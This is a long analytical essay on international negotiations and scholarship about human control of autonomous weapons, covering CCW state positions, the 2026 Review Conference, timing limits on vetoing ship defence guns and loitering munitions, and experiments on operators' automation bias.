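Israel and Türkiye both opposed any reading that would require a person to control the weapon continuously, though hardly anyone had asked for this. Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that the text does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase and sets no new legal standards. Ireland's proposed wording, which Norway and Pakistan supported, stated expressly that constant direct control was not implied.

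The deeper disagreement was about whether a human must assess each attack. The Chair had proposed letting people exercise control indirectly "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the weapon's use will comply with IHL. Israel wanted to delete this condition, arguing that IHL requires a lawful outcome but does not prescribe how decisions are made. It added that states can also exercise judgement through design, operating limits and mission planning.

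Without the condition, an army could approve a loitering munition for a type of mission and let its units launch it without anyone considering a village in that day's search area. Israel's argument has some force for distinction, which is partly about what an attack hits, but it is much weaker for precautions. People must verify targets and choose less harmful means before and during an attack, and an attacker who skips these steps has broken the rule even if the strike hits only soldiers.

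Canada was as flexible as Israel about methods but wanted to keep the condition. It understood judgement to mean that a human decides which actions will keep the anticipated effects lawful. Those actions can be direct or indirect forms of control, taken before or during the attack. In the valley, a commander might decide that a ten-minute search needs only a boundary and a timer, while a two-hour search also needs a live link. In Canada's view, a human must always make that choice but need not always choose supervision.

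Bangladesh was concerned that "indirectly" could in practice allow human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural", and wanted the determination to cover the circumstances of the attack as well as its anticipated effects. Nigeria likewise asked for wording that would exclude nominal involvement. An officer who signs a standing authorisation for a month of strikes has in a sense exercised indirect control, but has not judged any of the individual attacks. The texts do not specify when involvement becomes nominal.

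The ICRC told the group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, by anticipating, directing and limiting them. It agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. For example, a crew that fires a torpedo into an empty stretch of sea may control its effects even if nobody supervises or controls it after launch. Direct control may also be insufficient, since a crew with a perfect video link to a drone over a crowded market may still be unable to limit the harm.

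This position is the most useful because it ties the amount of control to what the law protects. It also largely answers the objection that human control contradicts autonomy. But it does not settle how confident the crew must be about the effects. The ICRC and Singapore disagree on the same question over "all possible strikes".

Russia accepts the principle of human control but rejects any common requirements for it. At the preparatory meeting in September, it called human control important for ensuring compliance with IHL, but said that states should decide on its specific forms and methods. It saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm. Armed forces need different methods of control for a minefield, a missile interceptor and a drone swarm, but if each state also decides whether its own method is sufficient, nobody else can show that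 the state has too little control. Austria warned at the same meeting against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law.

### Requirements or a menu?

States had a similar dispute over whether the listed measures should be mandatory. Israel described them as practical tools that states may use "where appropriate", and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Pakistan wanted mandatory language, or at least no language that made the measures optional.

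According to the ICRC, all the measures are needed for every autonomous weapon, though their details will vary. It pointed out that the list sets no maximum area or duration, and that in places it requires only that users be able to limit the weapon, not that they do so each time. For example, a commander must be able to confine a munition to a small area, but may choose a large one over open desert. On this reading, the list is a minimum specification for the weapon, which seems a modest demand. If a munition has no way to limit its search, the commander can't limit it, however dangerous the mission becomes.

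The Chair looked for wording that avoided settling whether the measures were mandatory or optional. Norway praised one of his drafts as "quite clever" because it made them neither. Such wording may have been the only way to reach consensus, but it postpones the dispute until someone has to apply the list.

The Chair's proposal had dropped the limit on the number of engagements on the grounds that "scale" already covered it. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC, among others, asked him to restore it. Norway argued that requiring new authorisation for a munition after a set number of strikes brings a person back into the attack before it departs too far from the original plan.

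The other item was the rule against weapons changing their own mission parameters. Israel wanted to ban only changes that would violate IHL, since software might update itself lawfully within limits that people had set. But somebody would then have to know whether a change was lawful before the weapon made it. Türkiye's statement on the last day suggests that the rule stayed in some form, by then as paragraph 36(d). Türkiye understands it to still allow autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has authorised.

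### The limits that the ICRC wants to add

The ICRC supported the July text as a basis for negotiation but considered it incomplete. Its working paper proposed two additional provisions, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of anti-personnel mines in the 1997 treaty that bans them. A munition that searches for tanks would remain lawful even though tanks have crews, because the vehicle triggers the strike.

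The other provision would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, warships and military radars. This would rule out strikes on troop buses, occupied hotels and other objects whose status can change while the weapon is searching for a target. The December text had included a looser restriction to "military objects", which does not clearly exclude a civilian bus in temporary military use.

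The ICRC also gives reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people that have little to do with how well a sensor recognises a surrender. Police could use such weapons in peacetime, when human rights law allows force only if absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify them. Before the Review Conference, the UN human rights office warned that these groups could find such weapons increasingly easy to obtain, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

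The ICRC describes these provisions as "additional and complementary to existing IHL", so it does not claim that current law already contains them. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. The group came closer to the ICRC's view on that point, because the December and July texts both prohibited using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

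Under the proposals, an army could not send autonomous drones against infantry in an isolated trench, or against a civilian lorry that has carried rockets every night for a week. It could still attack both with remotely piloted drones, if the link held. Whether this military disadvantage is acceptable depends on how often jamming would cut the link, and armed forces know much more about that than the diplomats in Geneva. The ICRC's case is strongest for weapons that target people, since even the simplest limits on area and time do little to protect a soldier who has just been wounded.

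### American policy

The United States has had a national policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The 2023 revision requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". This standard does not use the word "control". The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgement here means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

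To support this standard, the directive requires testing, training, clear interfaces for operators and senior approval. Its written requirements for the Pentagon's own staff are stricter than anything in the September report, because officials must sign off on specific weapons. But the department can revise this policy by itself, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

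That revision may already have happened. The 90-day deadline in the presidential memorandum of June 2026 fell on 3 September, the day the Chair circulated his revised draft in Geneva, so the 2023 wording may no longer be the current American standard.

According to Pakistan's summary, the American delegation proposed to the group that people put their judgements into effect through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. The proposal is close to the 2023 directive in treating judgement as the essential human contribution and control as one of several ways to carry it out. The phrase the group adopted in September fits American policy better than "human judgement and control" did, and American diplomats could accept it without promising more than the directive already requires.

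### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group passed its report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. It recommended that the conference endorse the agreed elements, "without prejudging" the nature of a future instrument, and decide what the group should do next.

Support for negotiating a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128). In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC counted 163 states behind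 this call. Assembly votes show how isolated the opponents are, but they create no obligations, and the CCW does not decide by majority.

In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed starting talks on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The Guardian reported that Russia drew out the talks to prevent tougher limits and that the United States did not support binding rules, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

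The conference agreed on a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. It chose this weaker verb because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

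Both assessments are fair. States had spent years discussing possible elements, and now they have a task and a date. But the consensus rule still applies, and at least three parties have stated firm opposition. Russia sees no need for new restrictions, the United States opposes a binding agreement, and Türkiye maintains that the group's work should not be a step towards one. Unless their positions change, the CCW is more likely to produce a political document by 2028 than a legally binding protocol. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the largest military powers probably would not.

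### What is binding now

No treaty yet explicitly requires human control over autonomous weapons. But international humanitarian law already binds everyone who uses them, through Additional Protocol I or customary law, and the existing protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bind the states that have accepted them.

The September report creates no new obligations, although parts of it contain the word "must". Türkiye, which has not joined AP I, said that these passages reflect only obligations each state already has, and that accepting them does not mean recognising them as customary law. Such statements make it harder for a court to treat the report as proof of what the law requires. A military lawyer can still cite it as a list of precautions that 128 states considered worth recording.

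A commander who launches a munition without limiting the number of strikes therefore does not break a separate rule on human control. Leaving out the limit is unlawful only if it was a feasible precaution that would have reduced the danger to civilians, or if nobody could keep the attack within the law without it.

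## What must an operator know and be able to do to be in control?

A sailor with a stop button can still have almost no control over the weapon. The display may not show what the weapon is about to hit, the stop command may arrive too late, or a standing order may forbid the sailor to press the button without asking an officer. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that lawful use of an autonomous weapon depends on people being able to foresee its effects, limit its operation as the law requires, and trace the results back to those responsible. But they find no general rule in IHL on how much human involvement this takes. Scholars have tried to supply one by working out when human control is "meaningful".

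### What makes control meaningful?

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control in 2018. Under the "tracking" condition, a weapon's behaviour must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Under the "tracing" condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

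Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy radars but would spare one in the grounds of a hospital. A munition that reacts only to radar signals will attack that radar anyway. Unless somebody has excluded the hospital from the search area or can call the munition off, the attack fails the tracking condition, even though an officer approved the launch. It fails the tracing condition if the officer does not understand the software and the engineers who do never learn where the army uses it.

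This account explains well why pressing a button is not the same as control, but it is hard to use as a test. An army can test a weapon in thousands of simulated scenes and count how often it does what the commander would have wanted, but the scenes include only situations that somebody thought of. Tracing is easier to check because it requires a particular person with particular knowledge.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini start from three roles for the human. The human is a fail-safe who keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, someone who can be held accountable, and the moral agent who decides about people's lives. A human check may help even when a weapon has a low error rate and performs no worse than soldiers overall, because image-recognition software sometimes makes bizarre mistakes that a person would easily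 catch.

They distinguish five levels of control:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can veto.
5. A program selects and attacks targets without human involvement after activation.

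Amoroso and Tamburrini would require one of the top two levels by default. States could agree on exceptions that depend on the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities. Human approval might be enough for targets that planners have already identified, and a human veto might be enough for systems that defend a ship or base against missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the fifth level altogether, which would rule out using a radar-hunting munition like the Harpy in its usual role.

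The scheme is clear, but its levels, like the "in the loop" labels, describe who does what and not how well they do it. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore treat training and design as separate requirements. States would also have to agree on every exception to their default, and the talks in Geneva give little reason to expect such agreement.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by SIPRI and the ICRC, proposes three types of measures to reduce or compensate for a weapon's unpredictability: limits on the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack; limits on the environment in which people use it; and human supervision. This approach more readily allows an unsupervised weapon with a narrow target profile in an empty stretch of sea. Inspectors can also measure some of these limits, for example in square kilometres or minutes. SIPRI and the ICRC add that armed forces should consider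 the criteria for human control while developing and buying a weapon, when it is easier to change.

### Control before and after the launch

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued in 2019 that the debate pays too much attention to the last person in the targeting chain. In ordinary air attacks, control is spread over the whole targeting process. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb on given coordinates may never see the target, because other people have identified it, estimated the civilian harm and approved the strike. If control had to lie entirely with the person who releases the weapon, many ordinary air strikes would not count as being under human control.

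NATO's procedure for planned strikes involves many people. As Sari describes it, analysts find a possible target and build a file on it, others check the quality of the intelligence, and a validation stage determines whether the target is lawful. The commander then approves the target. Immediately before the attack, someone must positively identify it, which means confirming that the object in view is the one in the file.

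Validation may come weeks before the strike, and it checks a file rather than the object. Only positive identification connects the file to the object, and an autonomous weapon performs that step itself. Good planning cannot fully make up for the missing human check when the weapon finds targets that nobody has seen, although Ekelhof is right about how armed forces work. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar objection to the Dutch government's "wider loop", the idea that commanders exercise control at the planning stage. They accept that this may work for known and mapped targets, but argue that it does not work for those that turn up during the mission.

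Lena Trabucco also divides control across the stages of a weapon's life, in three articles in *International Law Studies* on developers, commanders and operators. In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, she writes that operators guide a weapon by authorising updates or adjustments, observe how it behaves, and terminate an engagement that risks breaking the law or departing from the mission. She warns that in some ways operators have the least control of the three groups. A commander who restricts the area and the targets can prevent more harm than an operator who has to intervene at the last minute.

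In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command. They argue that human control depends on a reliable radio link and enough time to intervene, and that an enemy will try to deny both. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the mission. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this relationship to machines.

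Hepworth and colleagues give the fictional example of a driverless vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to ask for guidance if a detour would lengthen the journey by more than 5%. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour, the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour without guidance. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and they present the episode as successful mission command.

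That may be sensible for an ambulance, but it would be dangerous for a weapon. A munition that loses its link could extend its search into the next valley because its software infers that the commander still wants the launcher destroyed, and nobody could check that decision. The munition would also have no legal duties, unlike a human subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. Their model is still useful for its emphasis on clear orders, including orders about when the machine must report back. But a weapon's limits on area, time and targets should not depend on how its software interprets the commander's intent.

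### Five conditions that someone can check

According to Hepworth and colleagues, papers by Ekelhof and by Eklund (2020) find that definitions of meaningful human control share four elements: a trained and informed operator, a way to intervene in time, a predictable and reliable weapon, and accountability throughout the weapon's life. For a particular attack, this means that the people using the weapon must understand it, know the place, have time to judge, have the authority to refuse, and be able to stop the weapon or rely on limits that have the same effect.

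An operator can understand a weapon without reading its code. Trabucco points out that commanders need to know the risks of a particular system, though nobody expects them to know the physics of bullets in depth. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention*, treats control as managing the risk that the weapon will fail to do what the law requires of its user. He highlights complex software and the tendency of automated systems to fail in situations their developers did not prepare them for. An operator should therefore be able to name the civilian objects most likely to resemble the target, the weather that weakens the sensor, and what the weapon does when it loses contact. An examiner can test this in a simulator by introducing a fault without warning. Like the weapon's legal review, the test needs repeating when software updates affect targeting.

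The size of a training set is no substitute for such knowledge, because a crew cannot learn from it which civilian vehicles a missile confuses with tanks. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises software trained on more than 800,000 images. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that this many images would make less than ten hours of film at cinema speed, and question whether that is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, because carefully chosen still images can contain much more variety than continuous film.

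An operator needs to know how old the information about the target area is. A week-old photograph may still show where a school is, but even an hour-old photograph is little help in knowing who is on the road now. The commander needs enough information to judge the attack, and the operator needs enough to notice when the commander's assumptions no longer hold. For example, if the commander's plan depends on the road being empty, the operator should know this and have some way to see the road. Planners can record when each important observation was made and set a deadline for renewing it.

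An operator's margin for judgment is the time available minus the time a trained person needs to decide. An operator who needs fifteen seconds but has only ten has no real opportunity to decide. Armed forces can measure both times, and should do so with tired crews and several alarms at once.

The operator must also be allowed to refuse or stop an attack. One person should be enough to stop it, even if starting it requires a commander's approval. According to Sari, the British military manual makes a person's responsibility for precautions depend on whether they have any discretion in carrying out the attack, so an operator with this authority also has a duty to stop an unlawful one. An inspector can read the standing orders, but will learn more by asking who last stopped an exercise and what happened to them afterwards.

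The fifth condition has two alternatives because some weapons strike too fast or too far away for anyone to stop them. In those cases, limits on area, duration and targets can provide much of the control, but a commander must still know what triggers the weapon to choose the right limits. The five conditions can be shared among several people, but whoever decides on the attack must make sure that all of them are met.

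### How to stop a weapon

A stop command can have different effects. It can make a gun cease fire, or make a munition break off its dive and keep circling, fly home, disarm its warhead or destroy itself. Each option can cause problems. Self-destruction over a town may injure people, a disarmed munition may leave explosives in a field, and a ship's gun that stops firing exposes the crew to the next missile. The operator needs to know which effect the stop command will have, and the commander should choose a safe place for aborted munitions before launch.

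The radio link can work in two ways. With a stop command, the weapon continues until it receives an order to stop, so jamming removes the operator's control. With an expiring permission, the weapon must keep receiving authorisation and breaks off its attack when the signal ends. Jamming then makes the weapon safer for civilians but also gives the enemy an easy way to defeat it. A compromise is to let the weapon continue briefly after losing contact, within a small area the commander has already checked. The time allowed depends on how quickly civilians could enter the area.

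Even with a perfect communications link, an operator can call off a strike only up to a certain point. Suppose a munition starts its dive two kilometres from the target and flies at 100 metres a second, so it will hit in 20 seconds. The video takes one second to reach the operator, who needs eight seconds to notice a problem and respond. The command takes another second to arrive, and the munition needs three seconds to turn away. The whole process takes 13 seconds, during which the munition travels 1,300 metres. If a bus appears when the munition is a kilometre away, the operator cannot divert the munition in time.

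The display should show that point of no return. Otherwise the operator may believe that control lasts until impact, and a commander may rely on a safeguard that no longer exists. Designers can move the point by making the munition approach more slowly or circle once more before the dive, but both give the enemy more time to shoot it down.

Displays can also hide uncertainty. A red box labelled "launcher" looks the same whether the software rates the match at 99% or 55%. Trabucco warns that interfaces that conceal uncertainty or restrict overrides can make human intervention symbolic. The Pentagon's directive requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This is a good minimum, but "status" should include what the weapon is about to attack and what else that target might be.

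In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini also want weapons to give operators information in a form that people can understand, and to explain why they suggest or plan an attack. They acknowledged in 2019 that this was difficult with neural networks, whose internal workings do not correspond to human concepts. Explanations are probably most useful in training and planning, where a crew can learn, for example, that the software relies on a vehicle's outline and ignores its markings. During a 20-second dive, nobody has time to study an explanation, and a clear picture of the target and its surroundings is more useful.

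### Three weapons

A ship's defensive gun, a loitering munition that seeks out radars, and a small drone that homes in on a target its pilot chose all carry out the final stage of an attack without human guidance, but they meet the five conditions in different ways.

| Condition | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Radar-hunting munition | Drone that homes after its pilot loses contact |
|---|---|---|---|
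| Understanding | The crew knows which speeds, heights and courses trigger fire | The crew knows the signals in its library and what else emits them | The pilot knows how the tracker behaves if it loses sight of the target |
| Knowledge of the place | Good in open sea, worse near ports and air routes | Depends on the size of the area and the length of the search | The pilot has just seen the target on video |
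| Time to judge | Seconds for each missile | Possibly hours, but little during the dive | Usually enough before contact is lost, and none afterwards |
| Authority to refuse | The watch crew can leave automatic mode | The crew can call off the launch, and the attack if it has a link | The pilot can decline to select a target |
| Stop or limits | Both, but the limits matter more against fast missiles | Limits, and a link where feasible | Limits on what the drone does alone |

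### Fifty seconds on a warship

The American Phalanx gun has been in service since 1980. According to Sari, it searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input during the engagement. If its radar first detects a missile 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, the missile will arrive in 15,000 ÷ 300 = 50 seconds.

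The crew has less than the full 50 seconds to decide. Suppose the system needs five seconds to establish a track and the gun must open fire when the missile is 1.5 kilometres away, which is after 45 seconds. That leaves the crew 40 seconds. The table applies the same assumptions to other threats.

| Threat | Time until the gun must fire | Time left for a person |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drone at 50 m/s, seen at 15 km | 270 seconds | 265 seconds |
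| One missile at 300 m/s, seen at 15 km | 45 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Four such missiles arriving together | 45 seconds | 10 seconds each |
| One missile at 900 m/s, seen at 15 km | 15 seconds | 10 seconds |
| One missile at 300 m/s, seen at 5 km | About 12 seconds | About 7 seconds |

Critics object that a veto is empty at such speeds. If a crew member needs 15 seconds to compare a track with the known positions of friendly and civilian aircraft, they are right about the last three threats. They are wrong about the slow drone, and a single missile at 300 metres a second still leaves a prepared crew time to intervene. An armed force therefore cannot justify automatic fire against everything by pointing to the fastest missile it might face. (Whether people use such a veto well is a matter for the experiments in the next section.)

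If the operator does not respond in time, the result depends on whether the system needs approval to fire or fires unless the operator vetoes it. A ship's gun that needs approval will not fire, so an incoming missile may hit the ship, while a gun that fires unless vetoed may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft mistaken for a threat. Choosing the default therefore means deciding who should bear the risk of a late answer, and someone has to make that choice before the ship meets a threat.

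Defenders of automatic fire reply that limits set in advance can replace the veto. The captain might allow the gun to fire only within a sector closed to friendly aircraft, and only at objects that are low, fast and heading for the ship. Speed alone would be a poor limit, because an airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second, not much slower than the missile. But airliners cruise about ten kilometres up, while many anti-ship missiles fly just above the waves. Speed, height and course together distinguish airliners from missiles far better than an operator taking a hurried look at a screen.

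The reply is convincing for dangers the captain can foresee and describe in measurements, but weaker for surprises. A damaged friendly fighter might return low and fast, straight towards the ship, with its identification signal dead. The captain's limits would protect it only if it stayed out of the closed sector, which its pilot may be unable to do. If the pilot calls on the radio, a crew with 40 seconds may still save the aircraft, so the crew should keep a veto wherever there is time to use it.

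A person can also control the gun between attacks. An operator may not have time to assess the third missile in a salvo, but can switch off automatic mode after noticing that the gun has tracked seabirds for ten minutes. A captain can do so when the ship approaches a busy port. People have minutes to make these decisions.

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept Phalanx with a human supervisor who can veto its attacks. But when a missile leaves the crew ten seconds to respond, the narrow target profile and the closed airspace provide most of the protection for civilians. The SIPRI and ICRC approach better explains why this use can be acceptable, because it covers the target and the surroundings as well as the supervisor.

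### Hours over a valley

The argument from speed hardly applies to a loitering munition. Sari cites a report that the Harpy can search for two and a half hours. Usually nobody on the attacking side will die if it circles for another minute. With a communications link, it could show a crew what it has found and wait for a decision. But the enemy may switch off the radar while the munition waits, and the link may reveal where the crew is.

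Asking for approval also helps only if the crew has information that the munition lacks. If the display shows only a radio signal that matches a hostile radar, a human can do little more than repeat the software's comparison. To find out whether the radar stands beside a clinic, the crew needs a camera on the munition, another drone overhead or fresh reports from the ground. Without such information, a rule that requires a human to choose every target could produce many approvals with very little judgement.

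If the crew cannot get that information during the flight, the commander has to limit what the munition might encounter. Several short searches of small areas, with the ground checked again before each one, give more control than one search of two and a half hours. They also take more work and may miss a radar that switches on between flights. Where families or vehicles can move into the area within minutes, even short searches may not give enough control, and the commander should use a weapon that someone can guide to the target.

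A weapon is harder to understand when its software recognises objects by their appearance. A Harpy looks for hostile radar emissions, the feature that makes the object a target. Sari contrasts it with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns what a type of target looks like. If a similar weapon searched an area for artillery, its software would rely on learned visual features that only tend to go with artillery pieces. Nobody can list every civilian machine that such software might mistake for a howitzer, whereas a Harpy's crew could list the radar signals in its library. Such a weapon needs more testing in the places where people will use it, and tighter limits until its users know what mistakes it makes.

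### The last 600 metres

Ukrainian companies sell modules that let a small drone finish its attack when Russian jamming cuts the pilot's link. Wood and colleagues call this "last mile" autonomy. The pilot marks a vehicle and the software pursues it, as with early versions of the Switchblade 600. The pilot can therefore verify the target before the software takes over, as the law requires when a person has chosen the target.

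If contact ends 600 metres from the vehicle and the drone flies at 30 metres a second, nobody can intervene in the last 20 seconds. An artillery shell may be beyond recall for longer. A civilian may walk up to the vehicle in the drone's last 20 seconds, so the pilot should consider who is nearby before marking it. The commander can also limit how far the drone may fly without contact.

Wood and colleagues see reliability and targeting mistakes as the main concerns with these drones. For example, if the marked vehicle passes behind a bus, the tracker may start following the bus. The software can reduce this risk by breaking off when its estimated probability of still tracking the same object falls too low. Testers can measure how often this safeguard works in smoke, in traffic and among similar vehicles.

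The software could instead look for another vehicle of the same type. This would waste fewer drones, but the machine would then select a target the pilot had never checked. The same choice arises with the SPICE-250 bomb. According to Sari, its manufacturer lets the user's policy determine whether the bomb may attack something else when it cannot find its assigned target. A change in the settings can thus turn a weapon with a human-selected target into an autonomous one without visibly altering the hardware. The pilot must know which setting is active, and no one should change it without the commander's approval.

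## What do experiments show about people who supervise targeting machines?

An operator with the time and authority to stop a wrong attack may still let it go ahead because the screen shows a missile. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. People can also reject correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. An operator who ignores a correct warning that a vehicle is an ambulance endangers civilians just as much as one who believes a false report that it is a rocket launcher.

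### Missiles that need a new target

Some of the first experiments on targeting concerned the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile whose newer versions can be retargeted in flight. In the 2000s Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied how much of the retargeting decision to automate. In a test of a simple decision aid, controllers showed signs of automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve their performance. The aid was an early mock-up, so the test is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

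In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues had people act as planners who match missiles to missions, and expected them to rely more on the software when time was short. Under time pressure, the planners used the software significantly more often, but their strategies for solving the problem did not change significantly. Frequent use is therefore a poor measure of automation bias, because a planner can save time by letting the software do more of the searching, yet still compare the results as carefully as before and make the decision.

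### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured how people respond to worthless AI advice. They asked 135 students in a laboratory and 423 Americans online to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with the enemy symbol and four with the civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

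A robot then agreed or disagreed with each participant's answer. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot's introduction described it as fallible, but nobody told participants that its opinions were random. It disagreed in half of the rounds, regardless of whether the participant was right.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---:|---:|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
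| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against their first answer in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Most first answers were right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed, and deferring to it made people less accurate. In the rounds where the robot disagreed, the online participants' final answers were right less than half the time. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

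The word "overtrust" in the title is a little harsh on the participants. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, they never learned whether an answer had been right, and the online group rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Someone who half remembers a symbol and believes that the robot saw it clearly has good reason to switch answers. Their mistake was believing this, and the experiment gave them almost no way to correct it. They were like a crew given new targeting software without test results or reports on earlier strikes. A crew that has trained with the software for a year should know more.

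Participants stuck to their first answer more often when they had been confident of it, and they stuck to "civilians" more often than to "enemies". The second tendency would protect civilians if it held in war, but the task involved remembering symbols, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that it does not resemble real military procedures. They also did not include a human adviser, so their results cannot show that a machine sways people more than a colleague would.

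### Civilians in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn made that comparison in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained.

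Participants in the aircraft task changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. Holbrook's figures are much higher, but they cover only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the aircraft task, the advice was random and there were two possible answers, so about half of the recommendations would have confirmed the participant's first answer. The 23% also includes helpful changes, from a wrong answer to a right one.

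Advice from a human could be as persuasive as advice from an algorithm. The human analyst changed more answers than the algorithm when both were well tested, but the algorithm changed more when both were still in testing. People seem to have assumed that even unfinished software would be better at the task than a trainee.

Horowitz and Kahn focused on what participants already knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated how often people at each level changed their answer after advice from the algorithm. The estimate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% in the middle of the range and 16% for those with the most. They attribute the peak to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate their understanding. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are fairly small. The study also compares different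 people, whose education and work shaped what they knew, so it does not show that a course on AI would move an operator past the peak.

Participants who were less skilled at the task also switched their answers more often. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after more than 25% of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. The most accurate participants switched about 20% of the time for a well-tested algorithm and 16% for one still in testing, while the least accurate treated the two algorithms much alike. This is a reason for weapon operators to practise recognising vehicles and aircraft without software.

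### Cadets and soldiers

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets and compared their results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the algorithm's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill.

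The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between them. A sensible operator should behave as the cadets did, and the result suggests that experiments on civilians may exaggerate automation bias in armed forces. But the comparison cannot prove that military training was the reason, even with statistical adjustment. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they did so three years after the civilians, when AI tools had become much more common. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians managed only 52%, barely better than guessing.

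Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures are hard to accept as a measure of distrust. The advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include all rounds in which people kept a first answer that the algorithm had confirmed.

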